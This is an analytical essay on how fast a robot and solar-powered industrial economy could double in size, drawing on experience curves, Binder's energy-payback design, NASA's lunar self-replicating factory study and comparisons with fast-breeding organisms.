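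Lafond and colleagues tested for this kind of learning between firms by adding total war production to their estimates. The results were inconsistent and rarely significant. They are at most weak evidence against the reply, because knowledge may take longer than a war to spread between industries, and AI systems could spread it much faster. But they do mean that we can't assume the time trend would accelerate along with everything else, and some of it surely would not. For example, a designer who wants to know whether a bearing lasts five years can speed up the test only so far, although builders could partly avoid the problem by making machines that need to last only a few months.

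### How far a curve can be extended

Forethought applies its values of b to nine orders of magnitude of growth. The wartime records are much shorter. Ford made more jeeps than any of its other products in Lafond and colleagues' list, but it made fewer than 300,000, which is about five and a half orders of magnitude of growth from the first jeep. Solar panels have one of the longest records for a large manufactured product. Their cumulative installed capacity grew from less than a megawatt in the mid-1970s to more than a million megawatts now, which is over six orders of magnitude. Transistor production has grown by well over nine orders of magnitude, but it did so because transistors shrank.

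Forecasts also become less reliable the further ahead they reach. In the tests by Nagy and colleagues, the error (on a logarithmic scale) grew with the square of the number of years ahead, so looking twice as far ahead made it about four times as large. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* found that production was a slightly better guide than time over the longest periods, but gave this finding little weight because it had so few forecasts of that length.

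How much of a problem this is depends on where the count starts. If it starts with all the energy people use, there is room for only 2.7 orders of magnitude of growth, and many products have followed their cost curves over that range. If it starts with humanoids, there is room for nine orders of magnitude, but the curve has to hold over a much larger range than it has for jeeps or solar panels.

Experience curves could stop working long before that. In the discussion under Forethought's post, a commenter gave the example of firewood. Its cost probably stayed about the same for hundreds of thousands of years, while production grew by orders of magnitude, until people began to cut trees with machines. Davidson replied that he would expect curves to flatten as a technology nears its limits, and that people would then need research to find a new technology with its own curve. If so, a long experience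 curve is a series of shorter ones, and its slope depends on whether someone finds the next technology in time.

Complicated products may improve more slowly, and Lafond and colleagues mention one explanation. If engineers improve a design by trial and error, and each part depends on many others, they have to change several parts at once to make progress, and such changes succeed less often. An entire industrial system that can copy itself would be more complicated than anything whose costs people have recorded.

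### Parts that never get cheaper

A product can also stop getting cheaper because one part of it does. Suppose that 90% of the effort of copying a robot and everything it needs follows a curve with a b of 3, and the other 10% never falls. The doubling time is then

T = T0 × (0.1 + 0.9 × (N/N0)^(−1/3))

where N/N0 is the growth in the number of robots so far. However many robots there are, T cannot drop below a tenth of T0. If the first doubling takes a year, no later one can take less than about five weeks.

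| Growth so far | Doubling time if everything improves | Doubling time if a tenth never improves |
|---|---|---|
| Thousandfold | 5 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Millionfold | 3.7 days | 40 days |
| Billionfold | 8.8 hours | 37 days |

The last thousandfold increase in the number of robots shortens the doubling time by only three days. For robots to double every week, the part that never improves has to be less than 2% of the original effort, and for them to double every day, it has to be less than 0.2%.

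Such a part would be hard to notice in historical data. Over the first hundredfold increase in production, the cost in this example falls to 29% of its initial value, which gives a b of about 3.8. An economist with only that record would see an ordinary experience curve and no sign of a floor. But during the sixth tenfold increase, b would be about 25. A value of b measured over a hundredfold increase is therefore a poor guide to the next seven tenfold increases.

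The energy needed to make materials may put a floor under their cost, since chemistry sets a minimum for it. Land rent and patent royalties also put a floor under prices, but a robot economy does not have to copy them. A cost that has stayed the same for decades can still fall if designers find a way to do without the part. The floor in the table is therefore a limit only if all the alternatives have floors too, and the lowest of those is still high enough to matter.

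### Would superintelligent AI learn faster?

All the cost records come from industries that people ran. The commenter who expected superintelligent designers to learn more from each doubling argued that they would need fewer experiments and less hands-on experience. If so, AI would lower b.

Davidson thought instead that AI would give a single jump. He reasoned that superintelligent designers might learn ten times as much from each robot, but would still have to double production as many times as people do to halve the cost again. In his example, human designers would need 100 billion robots before the number of robots could double every month, and superintelligent designers would need 10 billion.

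The commenter asked Davidson whether he would say the same of ten-year-olds. If rich parents paid a group of children to build robots, would the children only need to build ten times as many as Tesla to make them as good and cheap as Tesla's? Davidson answered that the children might stop improving much earlier, or might never make a working robot. He suggested that human designers might likewise stop improving at a point where superintelligent AI would continue to improve.

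Davidson still resisted the idea of a permanently steeper curve, because it would make AI's advantage keep growing over many orders of magnitude, and he saw no reason why it should. To illustrate, if people have a b of 3 and AI has a b of 2, then after hundredfold growth AI has learned as much as people would have learned from ten times as many robots. After millionfold growth, it has learned as much as they would have from a thousand times as many.

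The commenter replied that this is what happens when one side reaches a plateau, since no amount of further production then lets it catch up. It also happens whenever an engineer gets something right the first time. Modern engineers can calculate how strong a rope bridge has to be and build one that holds, whereas ancient builders might have needed a thousand failures to reach the same design. Food scientists can detect a poison in a plant and add a step to remove it, while earlier societies took thousands of years to stumble on a safe way of cooking it.

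Davidson conceded that the ratio could become extreme if people reached a plateau and AI did not, though he described this as AI continuing along the same curve after people had stopped. He liked the examples from science, and said AI might discover equally powerful new ways of developing technology and learn perhaps 10,000 times as much from each robot. That could happen in one enormous jump, or gradually enough to look like a steeper curve. He also found it plausible that AI would have a better slope if experience curves flatten because people become less able to improve a technology as it gets more complicated. But he thought they usually flatten because the problems get harder, which would slow AI down too.

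A tenfold jump has a very different effect from a steeper curve, but the difference is much smaller for a 10,000-fold jump. With a b of 3, learning 10,000 times as much from each robot would make the final doubling time more than 20 times shorter, which is more than human designers would gain by improving b from 5 to 3. With a b of 10, the same jump would make the final doubling time only two and a half times shorter. A jump therefore helps least where the curve is already shallow. It doesn't help at all with a part whose cost has reached a physical limit.

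The plateau argument also counts against Forethought's calculation, which extends a human experience curve over nine orders of magnitude. If human curves flatten before that point, robots would reach the calculated speeds only if AI kept finding new technologies after people would have stopped finding them. The estimate would then already depend on AI learning better than people, so that advantage could not also be a reason to expect speeds above the estimate.

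The commenter also offered to bet that some car companies have steeper learning curves than others. Davidson agreed that they probably do over a few orders of magnitude, but expected the slopes to converge in the long run. The wartime shipyards fit the commenter's prediction. Lafond and colleagues cite a 1945 study by Searle, who found that the rate at which costs fell varied more between yards than between types of ship built in the same yard. This suggests that the rate depends partly on the producer. But the yards built only about 2,500 Liberty ships in total, too few to show whether their learning rates would eventually have converged.

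## Engineering and biology: the shortest possible doubling time

Robot builders can't expand a power system faster than it collects the energy needed to build more of it, however much they learn. A solar panel's *energy payback time* is the time it takes to produce as much energy as its makers used to build it. A panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and delivers 10 megajoules a day has a payback time of ten days. Experience might make the panel very cheap, for instance because robots do the work for almost nothing, but its payback time would still be ten days unless the makers also found a way to use less energy or collect more.

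If all the energy from the panels goes into making more panels, their growth rate is one divided by the payback time, and their number doubles in 0.69 times the payback time. In that case, panels with a payback time of ten days could double about once a week.

### Present-day solar panels

A commenter on Forethought's post argued that Forethought's fast doublings were impossible with solar power because solar panels take too long to generate the energy used to make them. A review the commenter cited put this time at one to four years, depending on the technology. The commenter concluded that a solar-powered factory would need at least a year to copy itself, and probably several years if it also had to build its own machinery and batteries. Aluminium smelters and chip factories cannot tolerate long shutdowns, so they would need a lot of stored energy for cloudy weather. Wind turbines at a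 site in Brazil did somewhat better, generating the energy used to make them in about half a year.

Even for present panels, one year is slightly too long as a minimum, since panels that pay back their energy in a year could double in a little over eight months. But the bigger problem is that the argument only covers present panels. Another commenter replied that there is no hard physical reason for payback to take a year instead of a day or two, and pointed out that plants such as duckweed can already double that quickly.

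The first commenter mostly agreed. Physics leaves little room for more efficient panels, so most of the improvement would have to come from using less energy to make them. The commenter expected this to work until the panels became too fragile to survive windstorms on earth.

### Binder's solar power system

In Part 4 of his series, Binder looks for the power system with the shortest energy payback time that engineers could plausibly build using known physics and a few decades of development. He thinks fossil fuels and nuclear power could also, in principle, recoup the energy invested in them within days or weeks, but fossil fuels would run out and nuclear plants take a long time to build.

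Most of the material in today's panels is there to make them last for decades outdoors. Since durable equipment is a poor investment in a fast-growing economy, Binder designs his to last one year. His panel is a plastic film that weighs 100 grams per square metre and resembles the sheeting that farmers spread over soil. Robots would unroll it on the ground and staple it down. The film contains two layers of perovskite, a crystal that absorbs light so strongly that half a micrometre is enough. Each square metre takes about 4 megajoules to make, nearly half of it for the plastic, and delivers an average of 40 watts. It therefore takes 28 hours to generate the energy used to make the panel itself.

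The rest of the system takes much more energy to build than the panel. To supply power at night, Binder uses iron-air batteries, which turn iron ore into metallic iron as they charge and let the iron rust again as they discharge. They return only about 55% of the energy put in, compared with 85 to 90% for lithium-ion batteries, but lithium-ion batteries contain about ten times as much material per unit of energy stored. Even so, it takes 3.8 megajoules to build enough iron-air batteries to deliver one megajoule each night.

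Power lines matter even more if factories are far from the panels. Binder's lines carry electricity at 500,000 volts through bare aluminium cables on steel towers. When the power travels 1,000 km, the lines and other electrical equipment account for 64% of the energy needed to build the system, the batteries for 19% and the panels for 17%. The system then takes about 10 days to generate the energy needed to build it. Over 3,000 km, it would take 28 days.

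The commenter's worry about storms is less serious than it seems, because the panels are such a small part of the total. If stronger panels took twice as much energy to make, the payback time would rise only from 10.4 to 12.2 days. Shorter panel lives would not do much harm either, because when panels double every 16 days, nearly three quarters of them are less than a month old.

Cloudy weather is a bigger problem, because Binder's batteries hold about 12 hours of power. By his figures, each additional day of storage would add 3.8 days to the payback time (this calculation is not in his post). Longer power lines could bring in electricity from sunnier places, but they would also lengthen the payback time.

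### How much less energy could materials take?

The 10-day figure assumes that materials take as much energy to produce as they do now. Thermodynamics sets a minimum on the energy needed to turn each material's raw ingredients into the finished substance. If every material were made with only that much energy, the payback time of the 1,000 km system would fall to about 3 days.

Industry probably won't get that far. The best iron and aluminium plants already use less than about twice the minimum energy, and that ratio has barely changed in decades. Getting closer usually takes more elaborate equipment, such as extra stages for recovering heat, and that equipment also takes energy to build. Making some other materials still takes far more than the minimum, but those processes have been hard to improve. Titanium producers, for example, have kept the same energy-intensive process because every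 attempt to replace it has failed.

An experience curve for energy would therefore flatten after a factor of about three, apart from savings from using less material. Binder has already taken most of those savings by making each layer about as thin as it can be while still working for a year.

### Delays and factories

Payback time is the ratio of energy in to energy out, so it leaves out delays, which matter more the faster the system grows. Most of the manufacturing steps in Binder's design take hours. The slowest, refining copper and nickel, takes about a week but uses little of the total energy. Robots must also wait for the sun, since a solar field finished at sunset produces nothing until morning. If transport takes no time, the average delay is 2.4 days, which lengthens the shortest doubling time of the 1,000 km system from 7 days to about 9.

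The factories have a larger effect. Binder gives the example of a cell for smelting aluminium, which takes 2.6 terajoules to build. It produces 810 tonnes of aluminium a year, which take 62 terajoules to make, so 16 days of production takes as much energy as building the cell. Spread over a year's output, the energy used to build the cell adds very little to each tonne. But if the economy grows by 10% a day, doubling every week, the average piece of equipment is only ten days old. Building the cell then adds 1.6 times the energy that the aluminium itself takes, so each tonne takes 2.6 times as much energy as it would if the cell took none to build.

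Adding this up over the 36 processes needed to build the system gives an equation for the growth rate g:

1/g = A + Bg

A is the payback time without factories, 10.4 days. B, which is 154 days², measures how much energy the factories take, and smelting aluminium accounts for 30% of it. The term Bg rises with g because faster growth leaves less time over which to spread the energy each factory takes. The solution is a growth rate of 5.4% a day, or a doubling time of 13 days. When Binder includes the delays in making materials and building factories, the doubling time rises to 16 days.

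The table gives all four of his main designs, with times in days.

| Design | Payback time now | Payback time at the thermodynamic minimum | Shortest doubling time with factories | Shortest doubling time with factories and delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power used on site, daytime only | 1.7 | 0.4 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Power used on site, with storage | 4.3 | 1.2 | 7.3 | 10 |
| Power sent 1,000 km, daytime only | 12.3 | 4.3 | 19 | 23 |
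| Power sent 1,000 km, with storage | 10.4 | 3.4 | 13 | 16 |

The first design pays back its energy more than twice as fast as the second but doubles hardly any faster. It has no storage, so its factories stand idle at night and the builders need more of them. Sending its power a long way also takes more energy, because the cables have to be thick enough for the midday peak.

Moving materials between factories adds delays. Binder finds that even if every link in the supply chain took twelve days, the shortest doubling times for the four designs would still be between about ten days and a month.

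Reaching the thermodynamic minimum would shorten the doubling time less than the payback times suggest. If the energy used to build factories fell in the same proportion as everything else, the equation would give a doubling time of about six days for the 1,000 km system, before accounting for delays. Binder does not make this calculation. With realistic delays, even a system built with the least energy that chemistry allows would probably take more than a week to double.

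### How reliable is the estimate?

The design depends on technology that nobody has yet deployed at scale. Perovskite panels with two absorbing layers have reached 28% efficiency in the laboratory, and Binder assumes 25% for mass-produced ones. His least certain assumption about the batteries is that a cheap catalyst will last a year, since it has so far lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. If it doesn't last, using simpler catalysts would lower the batteries' efficiency only from 55% to about 50%.

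The estimates for factories are weaker. Binder designed the power system with help from Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. He also had Claude work out the lightest factory that could perform each process for a year, and estimate how long robots would take to build it. Most of the estimated build times were two to three weeks, but the hottest plants took up to five because their linings crack if they heat up too quickly. Elsewhere in his series, Binder expects robot crews to take much longer to put up buildings, about two to three months. If each factory took two and a half months to build, the same method would give a doubling time of about 22 days instead of 16.

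Binder compared Claude's ten most important factories with the equipment that similar industries use now. Most were between one and six times lighter for the work they do. The exception was the fleet of delivery vehicles, which was 19 times lighter, mainly because it would run around the clock. When he repeated the calculation with the equipment that today's industries use, the doubling time rose from 13 days to 32, before delays. So doubling would still be very fast even if Claude's factories are far too light.

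More importantly, the estimate covers the power system and the factories that build it, but not the robots, vehicles and computer chips that the rest of the economy needs. Binder thinks mining and smelting would probably not slow growth much, but complex machinery might, because its supply chains are longer. He also finds complex machinery harder to analyse from first principles.

A single industry's payback time can also be a very loose limit on how fast a whole economy can grow. In Binder's input-output model of current technology, no industry's payback time rules out doubling every month, yet the whole economy takes seven months to double. His 16 days should therefore be read as the shortest time that energy allows for this design, and the economy around it could take several times longer.

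### NASA's self-copying factory

Some engineers have tried to design a complete system, including the robots and chips. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) reports on a NASA summer study of a factory that would copy itself on the moon. Rockets would deliver a 100-ton seed, with robots for mining, paving and assembly. The factory would then spread outwards under a roof of solar cells.

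The team's main concern was *closure*, a factory's ability to make all its own parts. Adding machines to make the missing parts may require still more machines, because the added machines have parts of their own. The team found no reason in principle why this should go on forever, since human industry as a whole makes all its own machines, but nobody knew how small a complete set of machines could be.

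Speed also depends on closure, because a factory that can make every part may still make some of them too slowly. In that case, the team's procedure was to redesign the machine or allow more time for copying.

Rare elements make closure much harder. If the factory used the same 84 elements as American industry, its robots would have to process about 3,000 kg of lunar soil for each kilogram of new factory. A simpler design with only 18 elements would require 45 kg. In either case, between 2 and 14 kg of soil would supply more than 90% of the material, and nearly all the rest of the soil would be processed to get the last few percent. The team suggested that importing those materials from earth might be cheaper. An economy that covers the earth has nowhere else to import from, so fast growth would favour robots made from a few common elements.

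According to Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), the team assumed the study's one-year replication time, so the figure is not evidence of how fast such a factory could replicate. The team assumed a seed of 100 tons for similar reasons, including that other studies had used comparable figures.

The seed's power supply might allow faster copying. The seed would use 1.7 megawatts, or about 540 megajoules over a year for each kilogram of the copy. If making machinery takes about 100 megajoules per kilogram, as a commenter on Forethought's post estimated, the same power would be enough to copy the seed in about ten weeks. This estimate considers only energy, not whether the machines could work that quickly.

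The design did include a chip factory, which weighed 7 tons and used about 1% of the power. But it was meant for chips of around 1980, and the machines that make today's chips are far more complicated.

### Building robots takes more power than running them

Forethought's ceiling of 10^14 robots is based on 100 watts per robot, which covers running the robots but not building them. If a robot weighs 100 kg and takes 100 megajoules per kilogram to make, building it takes 10 gigajoules. When the number of robots doubles every year, building new ones takes 220 watts for each existing robot. When it doubles every week, building takes about 11.5 kilowatts per existing robot, more than a hundred times what a robot needs to run. At that speed, the 10^16 watts implied by Forethought's ceiling would support only about 900 billion robots.

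The number of robots the earth can hold and the speed at which they double are therefore not separate inputs, as they are in Forethought's calculation. Robots double faster as their number grows, but the faster they double, the fewer of them the available power can support. If E is the energy needed to build a robot, the two limits meet when

N × (100 watts + 0.69 × E/T) = 10^16 watts

where N is the number of robots and T, the doubling time, follows the experience curve as before. The table gives the solutions for 100,000 robots at the start and a first doubling time of one year. (None of the sources makes this calculation.)

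| b | Final doubling time if building takes no energy | Shortest doubling time if each robot takes 10 gigajoules | Robots at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 seconds | 25 minutes | 2 billion |
| 3 | 8.8 hours | 2.5 days | 310 billion |
| 5 | 5.8 days | 13 days | 1.6 trillion |
| 10 | 46 days | 60 days | 7 trillion |

If b is 3, robots still reach the point of doubling every week but no longer come close to doubling every day. If b is 5, they fall well short of both.

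The energy needed to build a robot is fixed in the table, but in practice experience would lower it. It could not keep falling in proportion to cost for long. If it did, then with a b of 3 a kilogram of robot would eventually take about 0.15 megajoules to make, which is below the thermodynamic minimum of 6.6 megajoules per kilogram for steel and 29 for aluminium. If it instead fell to 10 megajoules per kilogram, close to the minimum for a robot made mostly of steel, the shortest doubling time would be about 34 hours for a b of 3 and nine days for a b of 5. Lighter robots would also shorten the doubling time, because each would take less energy to build.

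The table is too optimistic in another respect, because it leaves out the factories and the power system, which must also double. In Binder's 1,000 km design, a power system that doubled every 20 days would use more than half of its output to build more of itself, even without delays. With delays, a power system that doubled every 16 days would leave nothing for robots. The doubling time of 2.5 days is therefore impossible with this design, however much room there is.

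Whether robots reach this limit or the ceiling first depends on the starting point. With a b of 3, the number of robots has to grow about 12,000-fold before the doubling time falls to 16 days. If growth starts from 100,000 humanoids, that happens at 1.2 billion robots, when the earth still has plenty of room. After that, robots would multiply at a steady rate instead of an accelerating one, and more room would prolong growth but not speed it up. If growth starts from all present energy use, robots reach the ceiling first, because there is room for only 560-fold growth, and the doubling time never falls below 44 days.

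The energy needed to build robots also slows growth near the ceiling. Once all 10^16 watts were in use, the number of robots would keep growing, but no longer exponentially. That much power could build about a million robots a second at 10 gigajoules each, and fewer as more of it went to running the robots already built. Their number would take about two years to reach half of Forethought's 10^14. In the earlier calculation, which left out building energy, robots that doubled every week filled the earth in about a month.

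### Fast-breeding animals

Forethought instead estimates the maximum speed from how quickly living things multiply. At 29°C, a fruit fly develops from egg to adult in seven days, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. If every egg survives, two flies could become 202 in eight days, doubling about every 29 hours. Rats, a more cautious comparison, double in number in about six weeks in good conditions, according to a school biology textbook that Forethought cites.

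Some living things double much faster. Bacteria can double within hours, and Binder notes that the fastest algae do so every couple of hours. Forethought prefers a comparison with animals that have brains, because to be useful, the machines would have to build all the other machines in a modern economy as well as copy themselves. They would do this either by following built-in instincts or by taking instructions from AI systems.

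Forethought doubts that even fruit flies are capable enough to indicate how fast robots could double in number. Flies are weak, and no code would make one carry out arbitrary instructions as a computer chip does. A fly population that doubles every day shows that something with a brain can multiply that fast, but not that something able to build a steel mill could.

A commenter on Forethought's post made the more basic objection that animals don't make themselves from raw materials. They eat food that already contains amino acids and other complex compounds. The equivalent for a machine would be to find finished components left by an ancient civilisation. The commenter estimated that, for this reason, an animal's body takes only about 1 megajoule per kilogram to build, a hundredth of the figure for machinery.

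The NASA team had considered an extreme version of the same problem, in which a robot reproduces just by putting a fuse into another, otherwise complete robot. Its doubling time would be a few seconds, but that would not include the time taken to make the rest of the robot. Similarly, flies can double in a day only if something else has already grown their food.

Davidson replied that plants make their own food and can still double in hours or days, and gave duckweed as an example. The commenter found published doubling times for duckweed of 1.3 to 4.5 days, but did not think duckweed was a fair comparison with industry either, because it has almost no stem or roots to maintain. It also takes its carbon from the air and dissolved minerals from water, whereas industry has to crush and melt rock to get most of its elements.

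Both have a point. Duckweed shows that something can collect enough sunlight to build a copy of itself in a day or two, and Binder's plastic panel is about as fast, taking 28 hours to collect the energy needed to make it. His complete system is slower because it also has to store electricity, send it over long distances and build factories. Algae do none of these things, which is why he thinks nothing like them could power a real economy.

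### Could machines be as fast as living things?

Small machines might avoid some of these problems. Forethought expects them to multiply faster than large ones, partly because they have more surface for their weight and can take in materials more quickly. Davidson noted that metabolic rates differ about a hundredfold between a hummingbird and an elephant. The commenter who had compared animals with machinery agreed that surface matters but argued that the advantage fades when small machines pile up, because they get in one another's way and can't shed heat.

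Binder estimates that nanotechnology would still take weeks to double if it had to store power overnight and send it across a country, because it would need batteries and cables like any other system. If it could do everything locally, he cannot rule out doubling times of several days for the energy supply.

Another commenter suggested making robots out of living tissue. It would start with 1,000 engineered creatures the size of fruit flies, weighing a gram in total. If they doubled in number every two days, they and their descendants would weigh a billion tonnes after 100 days. They would then merge, through something like insect metamorphosis, into 10 billion robots of 100 kg each.

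Davidson called this a big jump, because metamorphosis changes the shape of one animal and he knew of no case in which millions of animals combine into a larger one. He added that larger and more sophisticated animals consistently take longer to reproduce, so it is unclear whether designers could avoid this pattern. Another critic thought designing such creatures would require so much understanding of biology that an AI capable of it would hardly need an industrial explosion.

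Robots that built copies of themselves from living things would also run out of material. The commenter who compared animals with machinery put the mass of the biosphere at about a trillion tonnes. Converting all of it would make only 10 trillion robots of 100 kg each, a tenth of Forethought's ceiling. After that, robots would have to make materials from air, water and rock.

Forethought's note describes a doubling time of days or weeks as an upper bound on speed. A reader asked why evolution should have found the fastest possible doubling time, since nobody thinks a cheetah's speed limits how fast a vehicle can go. Davidson conceded that he was wrong to call it an upper bound. He said that designers might do better than evolution, but that flies might also be unable to rebuild an economy, so the estimate could be wrong in either direction.

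The biological figures are therefore weak evidence for any particular minimum doubling time. The evidence from energy is stronger, and it suggests a minimum of weeks for a power system that can run an industrial economy. Binder's estimate is not a strict limit either, because someone could find a better design. But a design that doubled every day would have to do without long power lines, most of the storage and nearly all of the factories.

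### Why animals rarely multiply this fast for long

Within three months, the descendants of two fruit flies multiplying 101-fold every eight days would outweigh everything else alive. Wild flies never get close to this because food runs short and predators and disease kill most of the young. On average, each pair leaves about two offspring that survive to breed. Populations of fast breeders are usually near their carrying capacity, and they grow at full speed only when they reach new territory or recover from a crash. Laboratory flies can keep multiplying because researchers move them to fresh bottles of food.
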